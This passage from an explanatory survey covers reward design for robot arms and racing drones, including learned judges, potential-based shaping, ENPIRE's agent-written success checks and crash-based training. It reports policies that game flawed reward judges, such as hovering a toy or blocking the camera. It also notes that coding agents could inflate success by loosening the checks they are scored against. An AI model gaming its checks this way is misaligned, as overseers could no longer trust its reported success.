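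|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.8 | 49.5 | 83% |
| 100 | 98 | 45 | 31% |
| 500 | 490 | 25 | 5% |
| 900 | 882 | 5 | 0.6% |

If the errors were random, the robot could still learn to succeed, only more slowly, because a success would earn 0.98 on average and a failure 0.05. The errors are a problem when they all favour the same behaviour.

Suppose that 50 of the 900 failures end with the toy monkey held above the towel, and that the judge accepts 45 of those and no other failures. Its overall error rate on failures is still 5 percent, but holding the toy in the air now earns an average reward of 0.90. If the robot can put the toy down in 60 percent of its attempts, attempting it earns an average of 0.60 × 0.98, or 0.59. Hovering earns more reward until the robot can place the toy about 92 percent of the time, so training pushes the policy towards hovering. The final policy may pass the judge 90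 percent of the time without ever completing the task.

Testing the judge on earlier attempts would not have revealed this, because hovering was rare then. Training makes failures that earn a reward more common.

People can make the same mistake. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues described a simulated robot hand that learned from human judgements of video clips. The hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place itself between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be holding the object.

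### States that look right

In *RARM* (June 2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues tried to make a reward model that withholds its reward when its estimate is uncertain. The model compares the last few frames of an attempt with short clips from one successful demonstration, and estimates progress from the position of the best-matching clip in that demonstration. The robot receives a reward of 1 only if the match is strong enough and the progress is greater than any it has already made in that attempt, so it gains nothing more by staying still in a promising position.

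The model learned to compare clips by training on ordinary videos, without robot data. The threshold for a match is set by comparing the demonstration with itself.

To see how much reward a failure could collect, Yang and colleagues compared one successful and one failed attempt at folding a cloth. They gave every model the same rule, a point each time its estimate of progress reached a new high. With Robometer, the failed attempt earned 88 percent as much as the successful one. With their own model it earned 50 percent, but without the check on confidence it earned 189 percent, so the failure would have been worth almost twice as much as the success. This is a single pair of attempts, but tests on real arms point the same way. After 90 practice attempts, the policies succeeded this often in 30 trials:

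| Task | Before practice | Yes-or-no reward | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Hand object to other arm | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold cloth | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

Robometer helped more than a yes-or-no reward on cloth folding, where complete successes were rare. On the hand-over it did much worse, which suggests that misleading feedback throughout an attempt can be more harmful than sparse feedback at the end. (Robometer did far better in its own developers' tests, on different tasks and a different robot.)

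RARM's confidence check can only catch a wrong state that looks unfamiliar. If a badly gripped object looks the same as a well-gripped one, the match will be strong and the robot will get its reward. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that contact, force and grip firmness can be hard to see in ordinary camera images. Repetitive tasks are also difficult for their method, because the same view can belong to several stages.

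### Dense rewards learned from video

Cutting a video short can show an unfinished task, but not a robot dropping something. In *DenseReward* (July 2026), Fang, Dong and colleagues therefore produced accidents in simulation. They divided each task into reaching, grasping, lifting, moving and placing, then interfered at a chosen stage. Shifting the grasp point makes the gripper close on air, twisting the arm in transit makes the robot drop the object, and turning off collision avoidance makes it hit things. The simulator records when each accident happens, so the software can lower the score from that moment without human labels.

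The resulting model gives every frame a score between 0 and 1. Its average error was 0.081, compared with 0.230 for RoboReward 8B, but the correct answers followed DenseReward's own rules for how far a score should fall after an accident, which the other models had never learned. On real recordings, the model's error was 0.259. In real-world practice, adding its score to DSRL's usual reward raised success from 60 to 80 percent at stacking cups and from 40 to 70 percent at putting a ball in a basket, though each figure comes from only 10 trials.

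Adding a progress score directly to the reward can change which behaviour earns the most. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a football-playing program that gets a reward for touching the ball. It may learn to touch the ball over and over instead of trying to win.

DenseReward's real-arm formula leaves less scope for this, because it adds the score to a penalty of −1 per step, and the total before the final step is never positive. But a slow route can still earn a higher total than a fast one. Ten steps through states that score 0.2 total −8, while twenty steps through states that score 0.8 total −4. With the step penalty alone, the shorter route would have the higher total.

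### Potential-based shaping

Potential-based shaping avoids this problem by rewarding changes in progress. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be an estimate of how close the robot is to finishing. A move from s to s′ then earns an additional reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over two steps, the total reward is

[r₀ + γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[r₁ + γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

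The potential of the middle state has cancelled out. The same happens at every later step, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows, so after T steps the return R becomes

R′ = R + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The policy can't affect Φ(s₀), because the starting state is fixed. The other extra term shrinks to zero if the task continues indefinitely, with γ below 1 and Φ bounded. Every policy's return then changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999.

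Suppose the potential is 1 beside the ball and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 0.97. Moving to the ball gives a reward of 0.97, and moving away gives −1. The second step is discounted by a factor of 0.97, so the round trip gives 0.97 − 0.97 × 1 = 0. Single steps in a loop can earn a reward, but repeating the loop can't raise the total, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Waiting beside the ball gives −0.03 a step.

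The guarantee has several conditions:

- The γ in the formula must be the one the learner uses.
- The potential should depend on the state, not on the action. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts how a method for converting any reward into a potential that includes actions turned out to be able to change the best policy.
- If episodes end, every final state must have a potential of zero, according to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026).

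The last condition is easy to overlook. Suppose the arm crosses a safety limit after 20 steps, ending the attempt in a state with a potential of 0.9. If the software doesn't set that potential to zero, the failed attempt receives an extra reward of 0.97²⁰ × 0.9, or 0.49.

The potential doesn't have to be accurate, and it may change during training. A poor one can slow learning but can't change which policy is best. However, this guarantee applies to whatever reward the designer started with, so if the success signal rewards holding a monkey above a towel, shaping preserves that error too. The guarantee also doesn't cover how a half-trained policy will behave.

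The cancellation also means that a robot that lifts an object and drops it at the last step gets about the same total as one that never picked it up. To correct this, *Beyond Pixels* adds a second potential for the highest milestone reached so far, which doesn't fall when the object does. This addition can change the total only if the final state keeps its potential, so it conflicts with the condition on final states in episodes that really end.

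After 20 minutes of training with this method, a real arm inserted a peg in all 20 test attempts, while a yes-or-no reward had produced no successes. After an hour, the arm unscrewed a light bulb in only 9 of 20 attempts.

### ENPIRE: success checks written by coding agents

Instead of using one general judge for everything, engineers can have an AI system write a separate check for each task. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ENPIRE*, published in June, gave this job to coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs. With feedback from people, the agents first build three things for a real robot:

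- **Safety boundaries** restrict where and how the arm may move. Crossing one ends the attempt as a failure.
- **A success check** gives a reward of 1 or 0. The agent starts from a few minutes of labelled successes and failures, and has to meet targets for accuracy and speed on recordings that it may not train on.
- **A reset** returns the objects to a starting position. For one task, the program finds a graphics card in its socket, pulls it out and checks by the resistance at the gripper that it has a firm hold.

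The checks use more evidence than a single picture. To decide whether a zip tie is fastened, the program uses two cameras to check that the strap passes through the head, because one view could be misleading. To decide whether a pin is inserted, it combines the pin's alignment in the image with its depth and the force on the arm, so a hand that only blocked the camera would fail the check.

In the second stage, the agents try to improve the policy. They read research papers, change the training code, run experiments on the robot and study the recordings. They work without asking permission for each action and have full internet access, but they can no longer alter the success check, the reset or the boundaries. Otherwise, an agent could raise its success rate by making the check more lenient. A separate limit on gripping force should stop the gripper if a part is misaligned, so that nothing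 breaks.

When allowed eight tries at each task, the best policies reached 99 percent success on tasks that included pushing a T-shaped block into place, putting pins into 4 mm holes and cutting a zip tie. If the tries were independent, a robot that succeeded in only 44 percent of them would reach the same figure. Xiao and colleagues defend the measure because the policy can respond to its earlier failures, and recovering from them is a useful skill. That is reasonable when a pin misses its hole, but less so when a failed try can damage the part.

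All three agents, based on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI, solved the block-pushing task in simulation, two of them within about two hours. But two of the three failed on the real robot. Xiao and colleagues attribute the failures to friction, robot dynamics and object movements that vary from one trial to the next, which make it harder for an agent to tell whether a change to its program has helped.

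Using eight robots and eight agents instead of one of each cut the time to solve block-pushing from about five hours to two, and the time to solve pin insertion from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. But the amount of text the agents processed grew faster than the number of robots, and each robot spent more of its time idle while the agents read one another's results.

People still have to assess the checks and resets before practice begins, and an error they miss can have serious consequences. The same check is used to train the policy and to determine when the agents have reached their target, so a policy that exploits a flaw in the check would also appear to succeed. *RESET* (2026) criticizes this approach for putting hours of wear on the robot and requiring specially built resets and checks. Its method moves the trial and error into a simulation reconstructed from one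 real demonstration, and uses the physical robot only to run the finished program.

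## Learning to fly from crashes and race results

A drone's accelerometer registers a collision, and a race has a winner, so neither outcome needs a learned model to judge it. The harder problem in flight is damage, because a drone that hits a wall at speed may be wrecked, while an arm that misses a hole can usually try again. Two experiments, eight years apart, still trained drones mainly on the outcomes of their flights. In the first, a drone with a protective hull flew into real walls and furniture. In the second, racing drones did all their practice in simulation, including their early crashes.

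### Crashing on purpose

In *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) collected data from real crashes to teach a drone to avoid obstacles. They objected to two other methods, recording human pilots and training in simulation. Pilots do not fly into walls they could have avoided, so their recordings lack examples of what to avoid. Simulated images seemed good enough for empty corridors, but not for cluttered rooms.

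The researchers used a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a hobby drone with a camera and an accelerometer, inside a hull that kept its rotors from touching anything. The drone took off, picked a random direction and flew straight until it hit something. It then used camera-based tracking to return to its starting point and picked another direction, repeating this until a collision left it unable to recover. It crashed 11,500 times in 20 indoor spaces over 40 hours of flight, about once every 12.5 seconds.

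After each flight, software found the moment of impact in the accelerometer record. It labelled the first images of the flight "safe" and the last ones "near collision", and ignored those in between, so nobody had to label images by hand. This also avoids the credit assignment problem, because on a straight flight the last images before the impact should show whatever the drone hit. This rule of thumb can still mislabel images. If a flight began close to a wall, for example, even the "safe" images could show an obstacle nearby.

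The early flights were random. A network trained on them then steered the drone on further flights, which ended in a collision only when the network made a mistake. Those crashes provided examples of the situations the network still misjudged.

### Steering with a yes-or-no network

The network had already trained on ordinary photographs. From a camera image, it estimates the probability that the drone can safely fly straight ahead. To turn this single answer into steering, the software runs the network on the left part of the image, the whole image and the right part, which gives three probabilities, P_L, P_S and P_R. It then applies a fixed rule:

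- If P_S is above a threshold, the drone flies forward at a constant speed and turns at a rate proportional to P_R − P_L.
- Otherwise it stops and turns towards the side with the higher probability until P_S rises above the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the three values are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The drone keeps flying but curves to the left. If a chair then fills the middle of the image and P_S drops to 0.3, the drone stops and turns left until the view ahead is clear.

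This is classification, not full reinforcement learning. The system has no reward to maximize and no value function, and people wrote the steering rule. As in reinforcement learning, though, the network's own behaviour determined what data it received in the later flights.

Gandhi and colleagues tested the drone at six sites, with five runs per method at each. They compared it with a straight flight in the best available direction, and with a system that steered by a network's estimates of depth from a single image. Human pilots also flew the drone by joystick, after a practice flight, and could see only the picture from its camera. The table gives the average distance flown in metres:

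| Test site | Straight line | Depth network | Crash-trained network | Human pilots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with glass door | 3.3 | 3.1 | 27.9 | 84.0 |
| Office floor (seen in training) | 6.2 | 14.0 | 54.0 | 99.9 |
| Building entrance (seen in training) | 2.7 | 13.4 | 42.3 | 119.6 |
| Hallway | 6.2 | 24.9 | 115.2 | 95.7 |
| Same hallway with chairs | 2.7 | 25.5 | 86.9 | 69.3 |
| Corridors with right-angle turns | 4.2 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 70.6 |

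The crash-trained network flew two to nine times as far as the depth network. Its lead was largest at the glass door, probably because depth estimates tend to give the distance to what is behind the glass, whereas the crash-trained network's data included collisions with glass. The depth network also made errors at blank walls.

The drone did better than people only in the hallway, with and without chairs, and it flew more slowly than they did at every site. Two of the six sites had appeared in training, but the hallway had not, so familiarity doesn't explain the best results. With five runs per site, one long flight could shift an average considerably. The drone was also far from safe, since its flights in the corridors with right-angle turns lasted an average of 47 seconds.

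*Collision Replay* (Raistrick, Kulkarni and Fouhey, 2021) later made fuller use of each crash. A simulated robot wandered through buildings at random. When it bumped into something, the software labelled each earlier position with the number of steps left before the bump, so images from the middle of a walk were used too.

A random walk rarely takes the shortest route, so these labels tend to exaggerate the distance. If a robot starts 20 steps from a wall and moves towards it 80 percent of the time, and otherwise away, it takes an average of 33 steps to reach the wall but has about a 1 in 20 chance of arriving within 22. Raistrick and colleagues therefore trained their network to predict the range of possible times, and used the shortest plausible one as the distance to the nearest obstacle.

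### Rewarding progress towards the next gate

In drone racing, the aim is to fly through a series of gates as fast as possible. The obvious reward is a short lap time, but a drone has no lap time until it completes a lap, and a beginner hits a gate long before then. Song, Steinweg and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Drone Racing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore rewarded progress along the straight lines between gates. Most learned racers since then have used a reward of this kind, including Swift, which beat human champions in 2022. A common version is

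r = d_before − d_after

where d is the distance to the centre of the next gate, measured before and after each step.

In *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, Song, Romero and colleagues (2023) used a progress reward to train a policy within minutes in simulation. The policy flew a real drone at up to 108 km/h and outraced three professional pilots. The researchers also used the same learning algorithm to train a second policy to follow a precomputed fastest path. This second policy failed when the simulated physics became more realistic, while the first still passed every gate. They concluded that reinforcement learning performed better because it used a better objective, which left the drone free to choose its own path.

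But a progress reward still favours some paths over others. Suppose the next gate is 3 metres away, with a wall 1 metre in front of it. To get round the wall, the drone must first back off to 4 metres from the gate. It loses 1 by backing off and gains 4 by flying to the gate, for a total of 3, the same as for a straight flight with no wall. As in potential-based shaping, the intermediate distances cancel out, so a completed detour does not reduce the drone's total reward.

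The trouble is that a beginner can't complete the detour. Flying up to the wall and hovering there reliably earns 2. If the drone instead backs off, and then reaches the gate with probability p or earns nothing more, its average reward is 4p − 1. That exceeds 2 only when p is above ¾. If a failed detour also brings a crash penalty of 2, p has to exceed ⅚. Training therefore steers the drone towards the wall before it has practised the detour enough to succeed. Discounting makes matters worse, since the loss comes before the gain. (The example leaves out rewards from later gates, which would make the detour more attractive to a drone that could already reach them.)

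Designers can keep the progress reward and work around this problem. *Learning Minimum-Time Flight in Cluttered Environments* (Penicka, Song and colleagues, 2022) measured progress along a path that a planner had drawn around the obstacles. In the example, the drone earns 1 for every metre of a 5-metre path, including the metre that leads away from the gate. The trained policies avoided collisions in every test, while conventional planning and control avoided them in 40 percent of tests. Sharp corners in the path could still produce negative progress and block learning, so the researchers added a reward for the total distance covered and trained a slow policy before a fast one.

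Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) present *E2E-Fly*, a system for training and testing drones. They, too, recommend a large progress reward for aggressive flight. For races with obstacles, they start training on a clear track, then add a few obstacles, then many.

### Rewarding the race result

In December 2025, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, removed the progress reward altogether. They trained two policies against each other in simulation with a version of PPO, and rewarded each drone mainly for getting through the gates first:

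| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Passes a gate while leading | +10 |
| Passes a gate while behind | +5 |
| Completes a lap while leading | +50 |
| Has a crash that ends its flight | −2 |
| Touches something without ending its flight | −0.1 |
| Commands a rotation | −0.15 × (roll² + pitch²) − 0.05 × yaw² |

Roll, pitch and yaw here are the commanded rates of rotation about the drone's three axes. On a six-gate lap, a drone that leads throughout earns 110 before penalties, and one that trails throughout earns 30. The reward does not favour any route to a gate over another.

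The team used 32-gram Crazyflie drones on two small tracks. The simpler track was a figure of eight, and the more complex one included a steep dive between gates. Each track also had a version with obstacles that forced the drone to move away from the next gate before reaching it.

They first trained single drones, with either the progress reward or the sparse one, and gave each policy 50 simulated runs of three laps:

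| Track | Progress: lap time | Progress: runs completed | Sparse: lap time | Sparse: runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure of eight | 4.76 s | 100% | 5.29 s | 100% |
| Figure of eight, obstacles | – | 0% | 5.72 s | 98% |
| Complex | 5.68 s | 98% | 6.42 s | 94% |
| Complex, obstacles | – | 0% | 10.08 s | 0% |

With obstacles, the drone trained on progress never finished a lap. It collided 175 times on the figure of eight. On the complex track it hit no gates or obstacles, which would fit it stopping short of an obstacle and staying there. The drone trained on the sparse reward solved one of the two obstacle tracks, but its laps on clear tracks were 11 to 13 percent slower.

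The team then raced four kinds of policy against one another: the two single-drone policies, a pair-trained policy with progress and overtaking rewards, and the pair-trained policy with the sparse reward. The last of these won an average of 91.17 percent of its simulated races. On clear tracks, it beat the single-drone policy trained on progress in all 50 races on the figure of eight and in 42 of 50 on the complex track.

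The average somewhat overstates its performance, because four of its 12 match-ups were on tracks with obstacles against policies with progress rewards, which couldn't handle the obstacles. If it won all 200 of those races, its win rate in the others was about 87 percent. Its lowest win rates, 62 and 66 percent, came on the figure-of-eight track without obstacles, where opponents sometimes flew into it or behaved erratically.

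### How sparse the reward is

Pasumarti and colleagues conclude that sparse task rewards are enough to teach advanced flight. Their reward is sparser than one given for progress at every step, but it includes much more than the result of the race. A drone passes a gate about once a second, so a three-lap race can bring 18 gate bonuses, and a losing drone still gets half of each bonus. The bonuses break a long task into short pieces, much as OmniReset's starting states did for assembly. The reward also includes a penalty on rotation at every step, though this doesn't indicate where to fly.

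The crash penalty may matter less. A crash subtracts only 2 points directly, but it also ends the flight, so the drone misses every later bonus. *SkyDreamer* (2025), which describes a racing drone that flies by camera, reports that explicit collision penalties hindered learning and were no better than this loss of future reward.

The results for single drones are stronger evidence against the broad claim. Drones trained with the same reward but no opponent flew more slowly on clear tracks and completed no runs on the hardest track. Competition helped partly by adding pressure to fly fast, because a lone drone always leads and gets the full bonus for every gate, however late. Two drones that improve together may also keep the race close, so that its outcome remains informative. AlphaNIST achieves something similar by choosing starting states from which the robot succeeds about half the time.

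The comparison is also not entirely fair to progress rewards, because Pasumarti and colleagues did not combine them with a planned path or introduce obstacles in stages. They argue that a path planned in advance would not work if the obstacles moved. That is a reasonable objection to Penicka and colleagues' method, but not to training in stages.

Their own policy would also have trouble with moved obstacles. It receives the drone's position on the track but no information about obstacles, so it has to learn where they are by hitting them in simulation. If someone moved an obstacle before a race, the policy would fly as though the obstacle were still in its old place.

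### Real races, blocking and caution

The policies ran on real drones without further training. On the figure of eight, the average speed of the single-drone policy trained on progress differed by 0.76 metres per second between simulation and reality. For the competitive policy, the difference was 0.43 metres per second. The competitive policy also crashed less often and was the only one to complete the real figure of eight with obstacles.

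Both policies had trained in the same simulator with the same random variations in physics, so the difference probably came from the reward, the opponent or both. Pasumarti and colleagues suspect the opponent, which forces the drone into many situations it would not encounter when flying alone, but they did not test this.

Each match-up had only three real races. Even a policy that wins all three could have a true win rate as low as 37 percent, by the same 95 percent standard used for RL-100's perfect scores. On the complex track, the competitive policy won two races against the progress-trained one, and the third was a draw because of a collision. These results support the simulated ones on which policy is better, but there were too few races to estimate the size of the advantage precisely.

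The competitive policy also slowed down after its opponent crashed. On the complex track, it reached 9.9 metres per second against an active opponent and passed the final gate at 8.3. Once the opponent had crashed, its top speed fell to 8.7 and its speed at the final gate to 5.4. This slowdown follows from the reward, although nobody programmed it. With no opponent left, the drone gets the full bonuses as long as it keeps flying, so extra speed brings little benefit and more risk.

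The same reward can also encourage a drone to endanger an opponent. In one real race, a drone with a slight lead took a wide line into a gate and forced its rival to the outside, where the rival hit the frame. Pasumarti and colleagues present this as a learned blocking manoeuvre. The reward does not penalise the leader for the other drone's crash, and after the crash the leader can no longer lose its bonuses. Blocking is useful in a race, but this reward would be the wrong objective in shared airspace.

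In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) penalize drones for coming too close to each other and for colliding, with a larger penalty for faster impacts. When they raised the penalty for closeness, the drones crashed less but flew more slowly.

### Crashes against unfamiliar opponents

The competitive policy had its worst real-world results against a weak opponent, a policy trained in pairs with rewards for progress and overtaking. This opponent transferred badly to real drones and flew erratically, but all three races ended in draws. The competitive policy crashed in all three, twice while clearly ahead and once at the start, as both drones rushed for the central gate.

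This is distribution shift caused by another drone. The policy constantly receives its opponent's position and velocity, and in training that opponent was always a capable racer that had learned alongside it. When an opponent moves strangely, the policy therefore receives unfamiliar inputs, even if the track is the same and it could win easily by ignoring the opponent.

Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026), in *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, trained one drone to catch another in a net while the second learned to escape. In a large simulated arena, the pursuer caught the evader it had trained with in 66.5 percent of attempts, but caught a hovering target in only 20.7 percent. A basic rule that flies straight at the target caught the hovering drone every time. The pursuer had probably had little practice with a still target, because the trained evader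 was always trying to get away. Most of these failures were harmless timeouts, but Gavin and colleagues also saw drones crash when their opponents behaved unusually.

Training against more varied opponents helps. Geles and colleagues trained four racing policies together, and the policies learned to avoid one another almost perfectly by taking different lines. But when each policy raced against three copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60 percent of the race on average before crashing.

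The researchers then trained a policy against a changing mix of opponents. Earlier versions of the policy were the opponents 75 percent of the time. The rest came from a pool of 20 others, including some that had trained alone and ignored other drones. In four-drone races against copies of itself, the policy completed about 90 percent of the course. It was only slightly slower than policies trained alone, averaging 4.96 seconds per lap compared with 4.93. In eight-drone races, it completed 56 percent of the course.

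This system kept progress as its main reward, weighted 100 times as heavily as race position. Its success suggests that variety among opponents matters more for avoiding this kind of failure than whether the reward is sparse or dense. But Geles and colleagues did not test a sparse reward, and their track had no obstacles between the gates.

### How each experiment made failure affordable

Gandhi and colleagues could let a real drone crash repeatedly because its hull was easy to replace. But the drone still had to practise in real time. With about five minutes of flight per battery, 40 hours required at least 480 charges, and someone had to deal with the drone whenever it couldn't recover from a collision. The advantage was that the network learned from images of real glass and blank walls, so it didn't have to adapt from simulated images to real ones.

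A hull protects the drone better than it protects whatever the drone hits. This was tolerable indoors at low speed. The crash-trained drone averaged about half a metre per second in its tests, while the competitive racer averaged 5.9 metres per second against an active opponent. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so at these speeds the racer would carry about 140 times as much energy per gram into a collision.

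At such speeds, simulation is more practical. Gavin and colleagues' simulator simulated 231 days of flight in an hour and 35 minutes on one graphics processor, and no crash in it damaged anything. However, a policy can learn only from the failures that the simulator and its opponents produce. The erratic opponent caused crashes in real flights, after training had ended. Neither experiment included a separate system to guarantee that the drone would avoid collisions, so protection at that stage came from the drones' low weight and an enclosed flying area.

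Raistrick and colleagues suggest that where real crashes would be unsafe, a proximity sensor could register a "collision" whenever the robot came within about 10 centimetres of an obstacle. The robot would then learn from near misses, as long as it could stop or turn in the remaining distance.

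## Racing drones in unfamiliar conditions: Swift and its successors

In 2022 a drone called Swift raced three human champions and won 15 of 25 races on a track that its developers had mapped, simulated and flown beforehand. Researchers have since tested how well such drones fly on other tracks, in other halls and with faulty sensors.

### How Swift flew

Swift's policy did not receive camera images. Other software first turned them into an estimate of the drone's position and motion:

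- A tracking camera with built-in motion sensors estimated the drone's movement 100 times a second. Small errors in these estimates add up, so the estimated position drifts away from the real one.
- A neural network found the corners of the racing gates in the image. The software had a map of the track with every gate on it, so it could calculate the drone's position from the corners.
- A Kalman filter, a standard method for merging uncertain measurements, used the gate sightings to estimate the drift and subtract it.

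In one dimension, the filter's correction is

new estimate = old estimate + K × (measurement − old estimate)

where K lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the measurement is more trustworthy. If the filter puts the drift at 0.30 metres, a gate sighting implies 0.50 metres and K is 0.25, the new estimate is 0.35 metres.

The policy was a small network with two layers of 128 neurons. Its input was 31 numbers describing the drone's motion, the corners of the next gate and the previous command, and its output was a total thrust and three rotation rates. Training with PPO in simulation took 50 minutes on one workstation and rewarded the policy for making progress towards the next gate and keeping that gate in view.

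The developers then fitted the simulator to the real track. They flew the policy there three times, for about 50 seconds in all, while an external motion-capture system measured the drone's true position. They compared these measurements with the drone's own estimates to find its errors. The position errors looked random, so they built a statistical model (a Gaussian process) that generates new error histories of the same kind. The errors in the simulated physics looked repeatable, so the simulator corrected each acceleration using the five most similar recorded moments. The developers then trained the policy further with both models in place.

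This step made a large difference in simulated tests. Three alternatives completed the track under ideal conditions: a policy trained without the step, a policy trained with random variations in physics and sensing, and a conventional controller following a precomputed path. With realistic physics or sensing errors, none of them finished a lap, while Swift finished in every case. The comparison favoured Swift, because only Swift had data from the real track. When the developers gave the other three Swift's model of sensing errors, they completed more of the track, but still not reliably.

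The error models describe one drone with one set of sensors on one track. A new venue would need new measuring flights.

### Why Swift lost ten races

The human pilots practised on the track for a week. Swift then beat Alex Vanover in 5 of 9 races, Thomas Bitmatta in 4 of 7 and Marvin Schaepper in 6 of 9, and recorded the fastest race time by half a second. A drone that was only as good as its opponents would win at least 15 of the 25 races about 21 percent of the time, so these results are stronger evidence that Swift matched the champions than that it was better than them.

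Swift lost four races by colliding with its opponent, four by hitting a gate, and two because it was slower than the human pilot. Its developers named several weaknesses that made crashes more likely or made their consequences worse.

The perception software relied on the track looking as it had in training, so a change in lighting could make the system fail. Human pilots cope well with such changes. They also carry on after a crash if the drone can still fly, which Swift had not been trained to do.

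Swift also took the same risks whether it was ahead or behind, because its policy received no information about its opponent. Suppose that flying the last lap at full speed brings a 15 percent chance of crashing, and that flying it carefully cuts the chance to 5 percent but takes a second longer. A pilot who leads by two seconds should fly carefully, and one who trails by half a second should not. Swift would fly both laps the same way. (The competitive policy of Pasumarti and colleagues, by contrast, slowed down once its opponent had crashed.)

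### MonoRace: winning in an unfamiliar hall

*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that won a competition with much less site preparation. The event took place in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, on an 11-gate track in a 100-metre-long hall. The organisers supplied the drones, allowed no motion capture and did not let teams measure the track precisely. Each drone had a single camera and an inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration and rotation.

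MonoRace won the solo time trial, the drag race and the knockout tournament against human pilots, where it beat three world champions. The official results list no finishing times for the three champions in their heats against it, or for MonoRace in the final, so these wins depended on staying in the air as well as on speed. MonoRace was also faster, with a best run of 16.56 seconds, compared with 19.14 and 19.71 seconds for the two human pilots who lost in the semi-finals, in their own deciding heat.

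The policy has three layers of 64 neurons and sends commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. The team trained it in simulation with PPO, varying the simulated drone instead of fitting error models to the track. In each episode, the software drew new values for motor strength, drag and other properties, often up to 40 or 50 percent above or below the measured ones. On the fastest real lap, some forces differed from the basic model by more than 30 percent, but the drone stayed under control.

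The team prepared the gate detector for other surroundings by pasting pictures of gates onto photographs of warehouses, car parks and empty halls, then varying the colours, brightness and blur. The training set had seven such pictures for every real one. This addresses the weakness Swift's developers pointed out, although the detector still relies on gates being rectangular.

The hardware caused problems that nobody had simulated. A loose cable corrupted 8 to 75 percent of the camera images on ten flights. The software ignored gate corners that didn't fit the drone's estimated position, and the drone completed both laps on a flight where half the images were bad. When 75 percent were bad, it flew more than 25 metres without a usable image, passed one gate and hit the next.

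Crashes and repairs also shifted the camera's angle. To correct for this, the team recorded images while flying the drone with one of their slower, safer policies. They then adjusted the assumed angle until the expected outlines of the gates overlapped as much as possible with the outlines in the images.

The team also used that choice of policy to manage risk. They trained several policies, with finishing times ranging from about 16 to 23 seconds. The slowest succeeded in 88.4 percent of 43 flights, and Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of its failures to hardware or development problems. The policy that won the time trial succeeded in five of seven flights. In simulation, all of the policies succeeded about 90 percent of the time. The simulator predicted lap times well but crashes poorly. It did not accurately reproduce the errors in the drone's vision.

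MonoRace could not detect other drones. In a race between four autonomous drones, it took off first, caught up with a slower drone, flew into it and finished third.

### Policies that memorize a track

MonoRace handled an unfamiliar hall and a drone that behaved unexpectedly, but its policies had been trained on the track layout they raced. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained policies on one track each, using the same kind of method as Swift. When they tested these policies on new tracks, the success rate was 0.0 percent.

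Two experiments suggest why. In the first, the researchers took a policy trained on a figure of eight and added a gate on the path it already flew, so it didn't need to change course. The drone passed through the new gate, then became unstable and crashed. In the second, a policy turned the wrong way at the first gate of a new track because the first turn on its training track had gone that way. Both policies received the position of the next gate as an input, but each had apparently learned one fixed sequence of movements.

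To address this, the researchers trained one policy on many tracks at once. A generator draws a smooth closed curve through random points and places gates along it, so every track has at least one flyable path. When the reward on a track stops changing, the software becomes likely to replace that track with a new one. It made about 3,000 such replacements in a training run.

The resulting policy completed 69.8 percent of unseen tracks in simulation, compared with 2.4 percent for the strongest earlier method. A version that used images and some information about its own motion completed 60.8 percent. The design of the tracks mattered most. Placing gates at random instead of along a curve halved a score that combines success and speed. Replacing tracks at the right moment improved the score by about 10 percent, but replacing them at random lowered it slightly.

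Green and colleagues give the cost in speed as 14.52 percent. That figure expresses the difference as a share of the general policy's own lap time. Measured against the specialists, the general policy's laps took 18 percent longer on average, and the cost varied widely by track:

| Track | Specialist | General policy | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure8 | 2.55 s | 2.94 s | 15% |
| BigS | 4.10 s | 4.51 s | 10% |
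| Kidney | 2.34 s | 3.20 s | 37% |
| SplitS | 4.70 s | 5.14 s | 9% |

A team that knows the track in advance can recover the lost speed by training the general policy further on that track. This made the policy at least as fast as a specialist, with less than a quarter of the training a specialist needs from scratch.

On a real drone, the general policy flew all four of these tracks without a crash, and its laps were about 7 percent slower than in simulation. But in simulation it failed on three in ten unseen tracks, and Green and colleagues have not yet established how it handles moving gates, new obstacles or kinds of track that the generator doesn't produce.

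### What randomised training covers

MonoRace's varied physics and the generated tracks apply the same principle, usually called domain randomisation. If ξ stands for the conditions of an episode and p(ξ) for the distribution from which the software draws them, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[R(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from p(ξ)

where R is the return. The designer has to choose p, and the policy has no reason to prepare for anything outside it.

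Two other racing systems from 2026 suggest that the number of variations in training matters less than whether they include the kind of change the drone will meet. The policy in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* trained with randomly placed obstacles on a fixed layout. It handles new obstacle positions and small shifts of the gates, but fails on new layouts. In *Strategizing at Speed*, a policy for racing against other drones trained on four very different tracks. On unseen tracks in simulation, it consistently beat a conventional planner and did only slightly worse than policies trained for those tracks. Training variety also matters for opponents, since an unfamiliar one could make a drone crash even on a familiar track.

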